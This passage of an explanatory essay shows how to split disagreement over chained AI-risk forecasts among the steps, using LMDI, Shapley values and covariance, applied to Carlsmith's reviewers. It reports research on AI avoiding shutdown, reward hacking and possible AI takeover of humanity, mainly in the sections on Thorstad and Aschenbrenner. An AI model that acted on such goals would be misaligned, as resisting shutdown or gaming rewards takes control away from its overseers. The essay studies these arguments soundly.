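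These swaps are useful in a conversation, since each person can see how far their own total would move if the other persuaded them on one point. But they don't divide the gap into parts, because the changes don't add up to the gap of 4.9 points. The changes to Carlsmith's total, counting movement towards the superforecasters as positive, add up to 6.5 points, and the changes to the superforecasters' total add up to 2.0.

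The tool also finds cruxes only among the points its makers included. Readers of the post objected that the map left out how fast AI abilities will grow and how well current alignment techniques will hold up. Its ready-made "worldviews" of prominent figures are AI-generated guesses based on their public statements. The figures haven't endorsed these guesses, so a crux between two worldviews may not be a real disagreement between the people.

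### Why the order of the swaps matters

The parts do add up to the gap if each swap stays in place while the next is made, until one forecaster's chain has become the other's. Banks use this procedure, known as walk analysis, to explain why a forecast missed. The expected loss on a loan is also a product: the amount outstanding at default, times the probability of default, times the fraction lost in a default. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) shows that a walk can attribute the miss to different components depending on where it starts.

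In a simple sales example, a model predicts that a shop will sell 16 units at $2 each, for $32, but the shop sells 10 units at $1 each, for $10. Correcting the price first takes $16 off the forecast, and correcting the volume then takes off another $6. Correcting the volume first takes off $12, which leaves $10 for the price. Which error looks bigger therefore depends on the order of correction. This happens because $6 of the $22 gap comes from the two errors occurring together, and the analyst attributes all of it to whichever component they correct first.

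The six steps can be switched from Carlsmith's numbers to the superforecasters' in 720 possible orders, and the percentage points attributed to a step can vary widely with the order. Switching the first three steps raises Carlsmith's total to 10.3%, and switching disempowerment next lowers it by 9.0 points, almost twice the entire gap between the two forecasts. If high-impact failures and the final premise are switched first instead, the total falls to 0.83%, and switching disempowerment then lowers it by only 0.73 points. Switching disempowerment divides the total by eight in every order.

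### Turning log shares into percentage points

Log ratios don't depend on the order, but people usually want the gap in percentage points. The simplest conversion is to multiply each step's share of the log ratio by the gap. Disempowerment accounts for 65% of the log ratio, so its share of the 4.93-point gap is 3.2 points.

Energy economists use the same calculation under the name of the logarithmic mean Divisia index, or LMDI. They multiply each log ratio by the logarithmic mean of the two totals, which is

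L(P_A, P_B) = (P_A − P_B)/(ln P_A − ln P_B)

The logarithmic mean, L, of two different positive numbers lies between them. For 5.14% and 0.21% it is 1.54%, so each unit of log ratio accounts for 1.54 percentage points of the gap. Disempowerment has a log ratio of 2.079, and 2.079 × 1.54 is again 3.2 points. The parts add up to the whole gap because the log ratios add up to ln P_A − ln P_B, which cancels the denominator of L.

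The method grew out of attempts to explain changes in energy use. Ang (2015), in *LMDI decomposition approach*, traces this kind of analysis to studies of industrial electricity consumption in the early 1980s. Ang compared several versions in 2004 and concluded that LMDI was the best. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) followed with a practical guide. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2019) uses the method to estimate the savings from energy efficiency.

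Many of these studies start from the Kaya identity, which has the same form as a chain of steps. *Commercial building decarbonization across countries* (2026) describes the identity as breaking carbon emissions down into population, economic development, energy intensity and emission factors. In its usual form, emissions equal population times economic output per person, times energy used per unit of output, times carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. *A Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index Decomposition of CO2 Emissions from Energy Use* (2024) uses the identity and LMDI to look for the main influences on Romania's emissions between 2008 and 2022.

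Suppose a country's emissions fall from 100 million tonnes to 89 million while its population grows by 10% and output per person by 20%, energy per unit of output falls by 25%, and carbon dioxide per unit of energy falls by 10%. LMDI attributes increases of 9 million tonnes to population and 17 million to output per person, and decreases of 27 million to lower energy use per unit of output and 10 million to cleaner energy. The four parts add up to the fall of 11 million. The two increases partly offset the decreases, just as the steps where the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith partly offset the steps where they were less worried.

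Some economists leave the results as ratios. *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026) splits the change in American energy consumption per person between 2006 and 2022 into factors for activity, intensity and climate, which multiply to the observed change with no residual. In the same way, the six entries in the ratio column for Carlsmith and the superforecasters multiply to 24.6.

Converting the result to points makes it easier to communicate but adds no information, and it can mislead. The 3.2 points for disempowerment are a share of the gap, not the amount either total would move if the two sides agreed on that step. Carlsmith's total would move by 4.50 points if he adopted the superforecasters' probability, and theirs would move by 1.46 if they adopted his.

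LMDI also fails if someone gives a step a probability of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Mei and Lin follow Ang's advice to substitute a very small number, and suggest trying several to see whether the choice affects the result. In a chain, the step's log share rises slowly toward 100% as the substitute shrinks. If the superforecasters had given disempowerment 0%, its share would be 92% with a substitute of one in a million and 97% with one in a thousand trillion. A limit of 100% is reasonable, because someone who thinks one step is impossible has no need to argue about the others.

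### Averaging over every order

The main alternative is to keep working in percentage points, make the swaps in every possible order, and average each step's contribution across the orders. This average is the step's Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the sales example, price accounts for $16 in one order and $10 in the other, so its Shapley value is $13, and volume gets the remaining $9. LMDI gives $13.1 and $8.9.

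*Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that single out the Shapley value as a fair division. The parts add up to the whole, a component that never makes any difference gets nothing, and two components that always make the same difference get equal amounts. The division is also linear, meaning that if one quantity is the sum of two others, the amount each component gets for it is the sum of the amounts it gets for those two. According to Mei and Lin, LMDI has all of these properties except linearity.

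The Shapley method and LMDI are closely related. Applied to the logarithm of the total, the Shapley method gives each step its log ratio. This is because swapping one forecaster's probability for the other's changes the logarithm by the same amount in every order, so averaging over the orders has no effect. LMDI then rescales the log ratios so that they add up to the gap in ordinary units. Choosing between the methods therefore means choosing whether to measure each swap in ordinary units or on a log scale.

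The Shapley values for six steps are easy to compute because they require only 64 totals, one for each way of mixing the two forecasters' numbers. The table compares the Shapley values with the LMDI figures for Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

| Step | LMDI, in points | Shapley value, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Incentives | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| Alignment difficulty | −0.57 | −0.90 |
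| High-impact failures | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| Disempowerment | 3.20 | 3.13 |
| Catastrophe | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| Total | 4.93 | 4.93 |

Both methods rank the steps in the same order, so either can show which step mattered most here. Both also give disempowerment a little over 3 points. The Shapley values for the other steps are all further from zero than the other method's values, because some of the orderings that the Shapley method averages over pass through totals as high as 10.3%, where even a modest ratio changes the total by many points.

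Both also rely on chains that mix the two forecasters' estimates and that nobody believes. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, warn that the Shapley method works only if every mixture of old and new inputs makes sense, and advise combining inputs that depend on each other. Mixing Carlsmith's estimate for disempowerment with the superforecasters' estimate for high-impact failures is valid arithmetic, since both refer to the same defined events. But a superforecaster who came to share Carlsmith's view of disempowerment might well revise the estimate for high-impact failures too, and no method of dividing the existing gap can predict that revision.

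Merging steps can change the Shapley values of the other steps, but not their log shares. Suppose we merge the first four steps into one, the chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. The Shapley value of disempowerment drops from 3.13 points to 2.88, although neither estimate for that step has changed. Its log share is still 65% and its LMDI figure is still 3.20 points, and the merged step gets the sum of the four it replaced. This is a good reason to prefer log shares for a chain whose early steps could have been divided in several ways.

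## Which steps divide a group of forecasters

Log shares divide the gap between two forecasters' totals among the steps. Ten forecasters have 45 such gaps, so it is easier to measure the spread of all their totals and divide that among the steps.

### Variance and covariance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of spread. Var(ln P) measures how widely the group's totals are spread on a log scale, and Var(ln p_i) does the same for a single step. The covariance of two steps is positive if people who give one step a high probability tend to give the other a high one too, and negative if they tend to give the other a low one.

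Because ln P is the sum of the steps' logarithms, its variance is the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of their covariances:

Var(ln P) = Σ Var(ln p_i) + 2 Σ Cov(ln p_i, ln p_j)

The second sum runs over every pair of different steps and counts each pair once.

Covariances can matter as much as variances. Anna gave her two steps 10% and 50%, and Ben gave them 50% and 10%, so they disagreed about each step but both reached a total of 5%. The logarithm of each step has a variance of 0.65, but the covariance between the two logarithms is −0.65, and twice that cancels the two variances. If Anna had given 10% to both steps and Ben 50% to both, the variances would have been the same, but the covariance would have been +0.65. Their totals would have been 1% and 25%, and the variance of ln P would have been 2.59, four times that of the logarithm of either step.

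To get a single figure for each step, we can split each pair's contribution evenly between the two steps in it. A step then receives its own variance plus its covariances with all the other steps, which add up to its covariance with ln P. Its share of the group's disagreement is

share of step i = Cov(ln p_i, ln P) / Var(ln P)

The shares add up to 100%. A step's share is negative if people with high totals tend to give that step a low probability.

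A step's share is also the slope of the line that best predicts ln p_i from ln P. If the share is 25%, a forecaster whose overall estimate is ten times another's will tend to give that step a probability about 1.8 times as high, because 10^0.25 is about 1.8.

For two people, this formula gives the ordinary log share. For a larger group, it averages the log shares of every pair of people, weighting each pair by the square of the log ratio of their totals. Compared with a pair whose totals differ by a factor of 10, a pair whose totals differ by a factor of 100 therefore counts four times as much, and a pair whose totals differ by a factor of a million counts 36 times as much.

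### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each of its six steps. Carlsmith published the reviews in *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, with a spreadsheet of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

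The reviewers gave quick judgements. The instructions at the top of Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) ask for "rough subjective probabilities" and explain that Open Philanthropy wants only a loose sense of the reviewer's view. The reviewers had also just read Carlsmith's argument for his own numbers, which may have moved some of theirs closer to his. Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for three of the six steps.

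Nine reviewers gave a number for every step. The table adds Carlsmith's estimates from 2021 and multiplies each row.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
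| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

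The table leaves out three reviewers who didn't give six usable numbers. Nate Soares objected to the structure of the argument and replaced the six steps with three, which he put at 85%, 95% and 95%. Wallace gave no figure for the final premise. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave none for alignment difficulty and only bounds for several other steps, such as "<<1%" for disempowerment. The omissions affect both ends of the range, since Soares put the risk above 77% and Anonymous 2 put it below 0.001%.

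The spreadsheet also lists an overall probability for each reviewer. For nine of the ten people in the table, it is close to the product of their steps. Daniel Kokotajlo's is 65%, well above his product of 44%. In the LessWrong comments on the reviews, he explains that his view is more pessimistic than his product, partly because he worries that multiplying many steps gives too low an answer. Ben Garfinkel comments there that his product of 0.4% surprised him, since he would have predicted a couple of percent. The calculation below uses the products because only the products can be divided among the steps.

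### How much each step contributes

The following shares are a new calculation from the sixty estimates in the table. Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers published them.

| Step | Share with all ten people | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 47% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
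| Catastrophe | Under 1% | 11% |

With all ten people included, alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 83% of the disagreement. Most of that comes from David Thorstad, who put them at 0.1% and 0.5%. The lowest figures from anyone else are Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty and Aschenbrenner's 20% for disempowerment.

Carlsmith's total is about 230,000 times Thorstad's. His estimate is 400 times Thorstad's for alignment difficulty and 80 times for disempowerment, a combined factor of 32,000. The other four steps contribute a factor of about 7. If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's numbers for alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone, his total would rise to 0.7%, higher than Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's.

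Thorstad is in only nine of the 45 pairs of people, but those pairs make up 88% of the weight in the average because the two totals in each pair are so far apart. The ten-person shares therefore mostly reflect how Thorstad differs from the other nine. They closely match the log shares of his disagreement with Carlsmith alone, which are 48% for alignment difficulty and 35% for disempowerment.

Covariances between steps make up 57% of the variance of the ten totals, so the variances of the individual steps account for less than half of the disagreement. The covariance between alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone makes up 35%, mainly because Thorstad's estimates for both are extremely low.

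Without Thorstad, the variance of ln P falls from 15.7 to 2.3 and no step stands out. The share due to timelines rises from 1% to 20% because including him had hidden the connection between timelines and the totals. Among the other nine people, the two with the lowest totals also gave the lowest timelines estimates, but Thorstad has by far the lowest total and an above-average timelines estimate of 75%.

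Removing any other single person from the ten has little effect, leaving alignment difficulty between 47% and 49%.

### One sceptic on two scales

The scale determines which forecaster accounts for most of the variance. A forecaster's share of the variance is their squared distance from the group's mean, divided by the sum of everyone's squared distances. On a log scale, Thorstad accounts for 78% of the variance in the ten totals and Kokotajlo for 8%, whereas in percentage points Thorstad accounts for 6% and Kokotajlo for 56%.

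The mean total is 10.6%, so even a sceptic who estimates 0% is only 10.6 percentage points below it, while Kokotajlo is 33 points above it. On a log scale, there is no limit to how far below the mean a sceptic can be.

In percentage points, Thorstad's total of 0.00002% is about as far from the mean as Garfinkel's 0.4%. But Garfinkel's total is about 18,000 times Thorstad's, so the two may well lead to different decisions about how much to spend on reducing the risk. Someone who only wants to know whether the risk is closer to 1% or 40% can treat the two reviewers as agreeing. A log scale measures ratios, so its results for this group mostly reflect Thorstad's estimates.

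### Why Thorstad's numbers are so low

One LessWrong commenter "guffawed" at Thorstad's total and urged people to practise calibrating their probabilities. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, because anyone who spreads their belief over millions of possibilities must give most of them tiny probabilities. The same commenter still found some of the spreadsheet's numbers ridiculous.

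In his review, Thorstad asked for a clearer account of planning and of how much strategic awareness the argument requires. He also wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. He has since developed the point about instrumental convergence at length. In these later writings he explains why he doubts the premises, but not how he arrived at 0.1% and 0.5%.

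Thorstad's central objection is that the argument for catastrophe requires severe misalignment. The systems would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that it outweighs the harm. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned, he points out, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow humanity. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals and that developers may fail to notice them. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head, and another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But he thinks such examples fall far short of the misalignment the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

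Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that an advanced AI would take a badly worded instruction literally, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do in a long task with real opportunities to gain power, because a system can describe the right action without being disposed to take it.

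He also examines a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and then shuffle the rewards among the states. Actions that keep more options open tend to be best under more of these shuffles. Being switched off leaves the agent only one option, so under most shuffles it does better by staying on.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent can only do harmless things like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would choose to go there and stay. Either the danger has an easy fix, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do. He adds that an agent acts on the goals it has, so knowing what it would do under shuffled goals reveals little about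 its behaviour.

Disempowerment might also be unlikely if AI abilities improve slowly enough for people to respond. In an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes for the *Into AI Safety* podcast, Thorstad discussed his case against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours. He acknowledged that many people now worry about AI for reasons that don't depend on the hypothesis.

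If Thorstad is right, the published arguments fail to show that alignment is difficult in the sense Carlsmith needs. But an unproven claim isn't necessarily improbable, so a reader could accept every objection and still give the premise 10%. To lower that to 0.1%, the reader must also hold that a strong claim deserves a very low probability until somebody supports it. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, takes up that question and criticises what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". An example is giving a high-stakes claim a 1% chance and concluding that the stakes are high in expectation, however many credible models imply otherwise. Defenders of the 1% reply that a sceptic's starting point needs justifying too.

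### What divides the other nine

Garfinkel shares some of Thorstad's doubts. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he writes that the support for one of the main claims behind alignment difficulty is "essentially the traditional instrumental convergence hypothesis". According to the spreadsheet, he was sceptical of this hypothesis as Carlsmith stated it, and found it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power. Yet he gave alignment difficulty 15%, which is 150 times Thorstad's figure.

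Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Carlsmith's total is 9.9 times Aschenbrenner's because Carlsmith's estimates are 2.6 times as high for timelines, twice as high for disempowerment and 1.9 times as high for the final premise. Aschenbrenner names the correction of AI failures and the final premise as his main disagreements with the report, but timelines account for 42% of the gap between the totals on a log scale, compared with 30% for disempowerment and 28% for the final premise.

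Aschenbrenner put disempowerment at 20% because he expects powerful actors to keep one another in check. He compares a misaligned AI to China, which he describes as a power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people that hasn't taken over the world. A dangerous AI would also face rivals, including other AI systems that people could use to defend against it. Governments could intercept shipments of computer chips or destroy the AI's data centres. He thinks a takeover would need either an extremely rapid jump in one system's abilities or many systems that fail in the same way and deceive people together for years.

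Carlsmith answered in the same document that a takeover doesn't require a single dominant system. Chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans collectively, even though no individual human rules the world. Misaligned systems could similarly compete fiercely with one another and leave people unable to compete with any of them. He adds that many systems might fail at once because, if nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone building them will build misaligned ones. He suspects that much of the disagreement is about whether people, using tools they can control, would remain competitive. Aschenbrenner is confident that they would, while Carlsmith thinks most of people's advantages would be temporary.

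Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, was optimistic for a different reason, giving high-impact failures only 10% because early warnings and feedback were expected to prevent them. This low figure gives high-impact failures the largest variance of any step among the nine people, 35% of the sum of the six step variances. The step's share of the disagreement is only 17%, because Anonymous 1 gave 80% or more to timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and so had a total near the middle of the group. The final premise has only 4% of the summed variances but an 11% share of the disagreement, because the people who doubt it mostly have low totals anyway.

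The largest gap among the nine forecasters is between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, whose totals differ by a factor of 108. Their estimates differ by a factor of 5 for alignment difficulty, 3.2 for disempowerment, 2.6 for timelines and less than 2 for each of the other steps. So even a hundredfold disagreement can come from moderate differences on several steps. A couple of steps account for most of the group's disagreement only when a forecaster gives them very low probabilities.

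Nine people are too few to rank the steps reliably. Leaving out Garfinkel as well as Thorstad cuts alignment difficulty's share from 25% to about 13%. Adding Wallace, who gave timelines 10%, would make timelines the largest step at 27%, if we use Carlsmith's 95% for his missing figure. But no step's share exceeds 30%, whichever one of the nine we leave out. A different extreme sceptic could also have doubted different steps. Anonymous 2, for example, gave very low figures for disempowerment and the final premise, although according to the spreadsheet this reviewer may have misread the final premise.

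### Newer estimates

The reviewers gave these estimates between 2021 and 2023, and the timeline estimates are now the most outdated. If all nine reviewers gave the same figure for timelines and kept their other numbers, the variance of ln P would fall by about a third. High-impact failures would then account for 30% of the remaining variance, alignment difficulty for 27%, and disempowerment for 26%.

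Nobody seems to have collected a comparable set of estimates for Carlsmith's six steps since then. Some people have published chains of their own. One responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gives these chances for each step on the way to disaster:

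| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| People don't shut it down after a near miss | 40% |
| It is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The stage estimates multiply to 2.6%. In *Bentham's Bulldog Is Wrong About AI Risk*, the AI safety researcher Max Harms argues that calling each estimate conditional on the earlier stages doesn't remove the danger of multiplying them. Other readers disputed many of the individual probabilities.

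The five steps don't match Carlsmith's six, so these numbers can't go in the reviewers' table. A critic has the most room to raise the total at the two alignment steps. Raising both to 90% would multiply the total by nine, to 23%, while making it certain that people build superintelligent AI would only raise it to 2.9%.

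## How far very small step estimates can be trusted

On a log scale, the drop from 1% to 0.01% is as large as the drop from certainty to 1%, yet many people would call both 1% and 0.01% "very unlikely". The largest log shares so far came from estimates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.1%, so it matters whether people can tell such small numbers apart.

### Asking for odds instead of percentages

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists discussed threats to humanity throughout the tournament but barely changed each other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6% (Forecasting Research Institute,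 *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5%. It then asked people from the same sample again, in an experiment that Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. This time the respondents first saw about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

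| Median estimate by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both ratios are larger than the 230,000-fold gap between Carlsmith's total and Thorstad's. If changing the question can change estimates by that much, a gap of that size between two people may not come from their beliefs about AI.

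The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the estimate for extinction from AI in the first survey and twice as high in the second. If a format shifts everyone's numbers by the same factor, the log ratio between two people stays the same. But if one forecaster thinks in percentages and the other in odds, the log ratio also includes the difference in format.

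The second survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change affected the answers. A cleaner test would give some people odds with only common examples, such as rolling a five on a die, and give others percentages with the rare examples. When the institute tried removing the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may only mean that the risk is very low.

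At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Their answers would probably shift less, because they have more practice with probabilities and many had settled views beforehand. But even a shift a thousand times smaller would change the estimate by a factor of several hundred. The survey also asked about extinction directly, and people may give less extreme answers when asked about one step with the earlier steps taken as given.

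Examples can improve an estimate as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then moved to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, because there are no mortality statistics for it.

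*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Stating both risks per 100,000 people avoids this problem.

### Rounding and calibration at the low end

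People who forecast in percentages tend to use round numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts about world politics from the Good Judgment Project. They found that 49% were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of five.

Rounding to the nearest five percentage points does little harm in the middle of the scale, where 42% becomes 40%, a relative change of about 5%. Near the bottom, 3% becomes 5%, an increase of two thirds, and 2% becomes zero.

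To test whether the finer distinctions carried information, Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band and measured the change in accuracy. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. With seven equal bands, every forecast from 0% to 14% becomes about 7%. This rounding made superforecasters' scores in that band 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3% worse but slightly improved the median.

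The best forecasters can distinguish 1% from 7%. Many others would score no worse if they called everything in that range 7%. We can't learn much from either result about whether forecasters can distinguish 1% from 0.01%, because the Brier score hardly separates them. The two forecasts score 0.0001 and almost 0 if the event doesn't happen, and 0.98 and almost 1 if it does.

A logarithmic score would separate them, since it penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. But 19% of the forecasts in the data were exactly 0% or 100%, and a single wrong one gets an infinite penalty, so Friedman and colleagues had to change those forecasts before they could use the score. After this change, widening the bottom band improved the median score by 7.5% for forecasters as a whole but worsened it by 55% for superforecasters.

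A tournament with a few hundred questions is also too small to check a 0.01% forecast, let alone one about 2070. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.01% to many unrelated events and none of them happens. Ruling out a true rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 such events, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Friedman and colleagues' data covered 380 questions in total, with forecasts made an average of 76 days ahead.

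The few checks on forecasts about AI give reason to distrust low probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that have since been resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. They had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks, while domain experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

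Events with a 2.3% chance do happen, and these four results are far from independent, because one underestimate of AI progress would explain them all. The results are a reason to distrust low estimates for the timelines step. They give much less reason to distrust low estimates for the disempowerment step, where the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave their lowest figure and where the outcome would depend on how people and governments respond.

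### Bounds, corrections and zeros

Some of the smallest figures in the data are doubtful as estimates. In Good Judgment's original data on Carlsmith's six steps, one superforecaster answered 0.01% to several questions. Carlsmith read the superforecaster's written review and thought different answers fit it better. In the public spreadsheet, he replaced the figures with "No answer", "Less than .5%", "<.5% or 5%" and "Well below .5%".

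Reading "well below 0.5%" as 0.001% instead of 0.1% multiplies the ratio between that estimate and any higher one by 100. The same problem applies to the "<<1%" that one of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers gave for disempowerment. Such answers are safer to treat as upper bounds. Compared with Carlsmith's 40%, "less than 1%" means a ratio of more than 40, and the data don't support anything more exact.

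Medians largely avoid the problem, since making the lowest answer even lower doesn't change the median. But covariance shares and geometric means, which average the logarithms, depend on the exact value of every answer.

An answer of 0% causes a bigger problem than a very small one, because its logarithm is minus infinity. Several superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI by 2100. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, leaves the zeros out of its averages. This makes the averages possible to calculate, but it removes the most sceptical people and so makes the group look more worried than it was. Even without the zeros, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest.

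The alternative, as with LMDI, is to replace the zero with a small number. The choice of number matters more when another step also has a very low estimate. Suppose a critic agrees with Carlsmith on four of his steps but gives alignment difficulty 1% and disempowerment 0%, where Carlsmith gives both 40%.

| Number used for 0% | Critic's total | Log share of alignment difficulty | Log share of disempowerment |
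|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0032% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.00032% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 0.000032% | 31% | 69% |

If the analyst substitutes 1%, disempowerment and alignment difficulty account for equal shares of the disagreement. If the analyst substitutes 0.01%, disempowerment accounts for more than twice as much as alignment difficulty. The critic's opinion is the same in every row.

### Evidence against a step, or no evidence at all

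Even a carefully chosen 0.1% can be ambiguous. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, that a single probability does not distinguish evidence against an event from ignorance about it.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But it could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all three do. Lohn calls the lower bound the Belief and the upper bound the Plausibility.

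Lohn writes a forecaster's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

By this formula, two people can both estimate 0.1% from very different amounts of evidence. One might have C = 0.001, N = 0.999 and no ignorance, so the Plausibility is also 0.1%. The other might have C = 0.00001, N = 0.00999 and I = 0.99. This person has seen very little evidence, nearly all of it against the step, and the Plausibility is 99%. New evidence would probably move the second person's estimate much further.

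Forecasters with very different probabilities can also have the same Belief. Lohn takes two groups whose probabilities of AI catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%, and shows that both could have a Belief of 0.0005, which means they would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe. The whole 250-fold gap would then come from how much evidence they see against it and how much they think they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and their stated reasons suggest that they differed about the evidence as well.

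His remedy is to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong the evidence is against it. In a chain, these questions would make most sense at the steps with the lowest numbers. A log ratio of 5 could then come with a note on whether the sceptic has evidence against the step or has merely seen no evidence for it.

The formula is questionable, though, because someone who admits to 99% ignorance might not say 0.1%. If the second person split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the answer would be close to 50%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts can give odd and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit as probabilities. People have also had less practice with them.

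### Whether there is a right number to find

A more radical argument from 2026 is that an unprecedented catastrophe has no canonical probability, meaning one that all reasonable scientific frameworks would converge on given the available evidence. An asteroid strike does have one, even if nobody has seen a strike like it, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation narrows the estimate. People disagree about the mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe.

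The argument uses Bayes' rule, which says that the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety may fit everything seen so far about equally well. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and people keep roughly the probabilities they started with. New evidence can even widen their disagreement, for example if an AI system's finding many security flaws counts as a warning in one framework and as progress in another.

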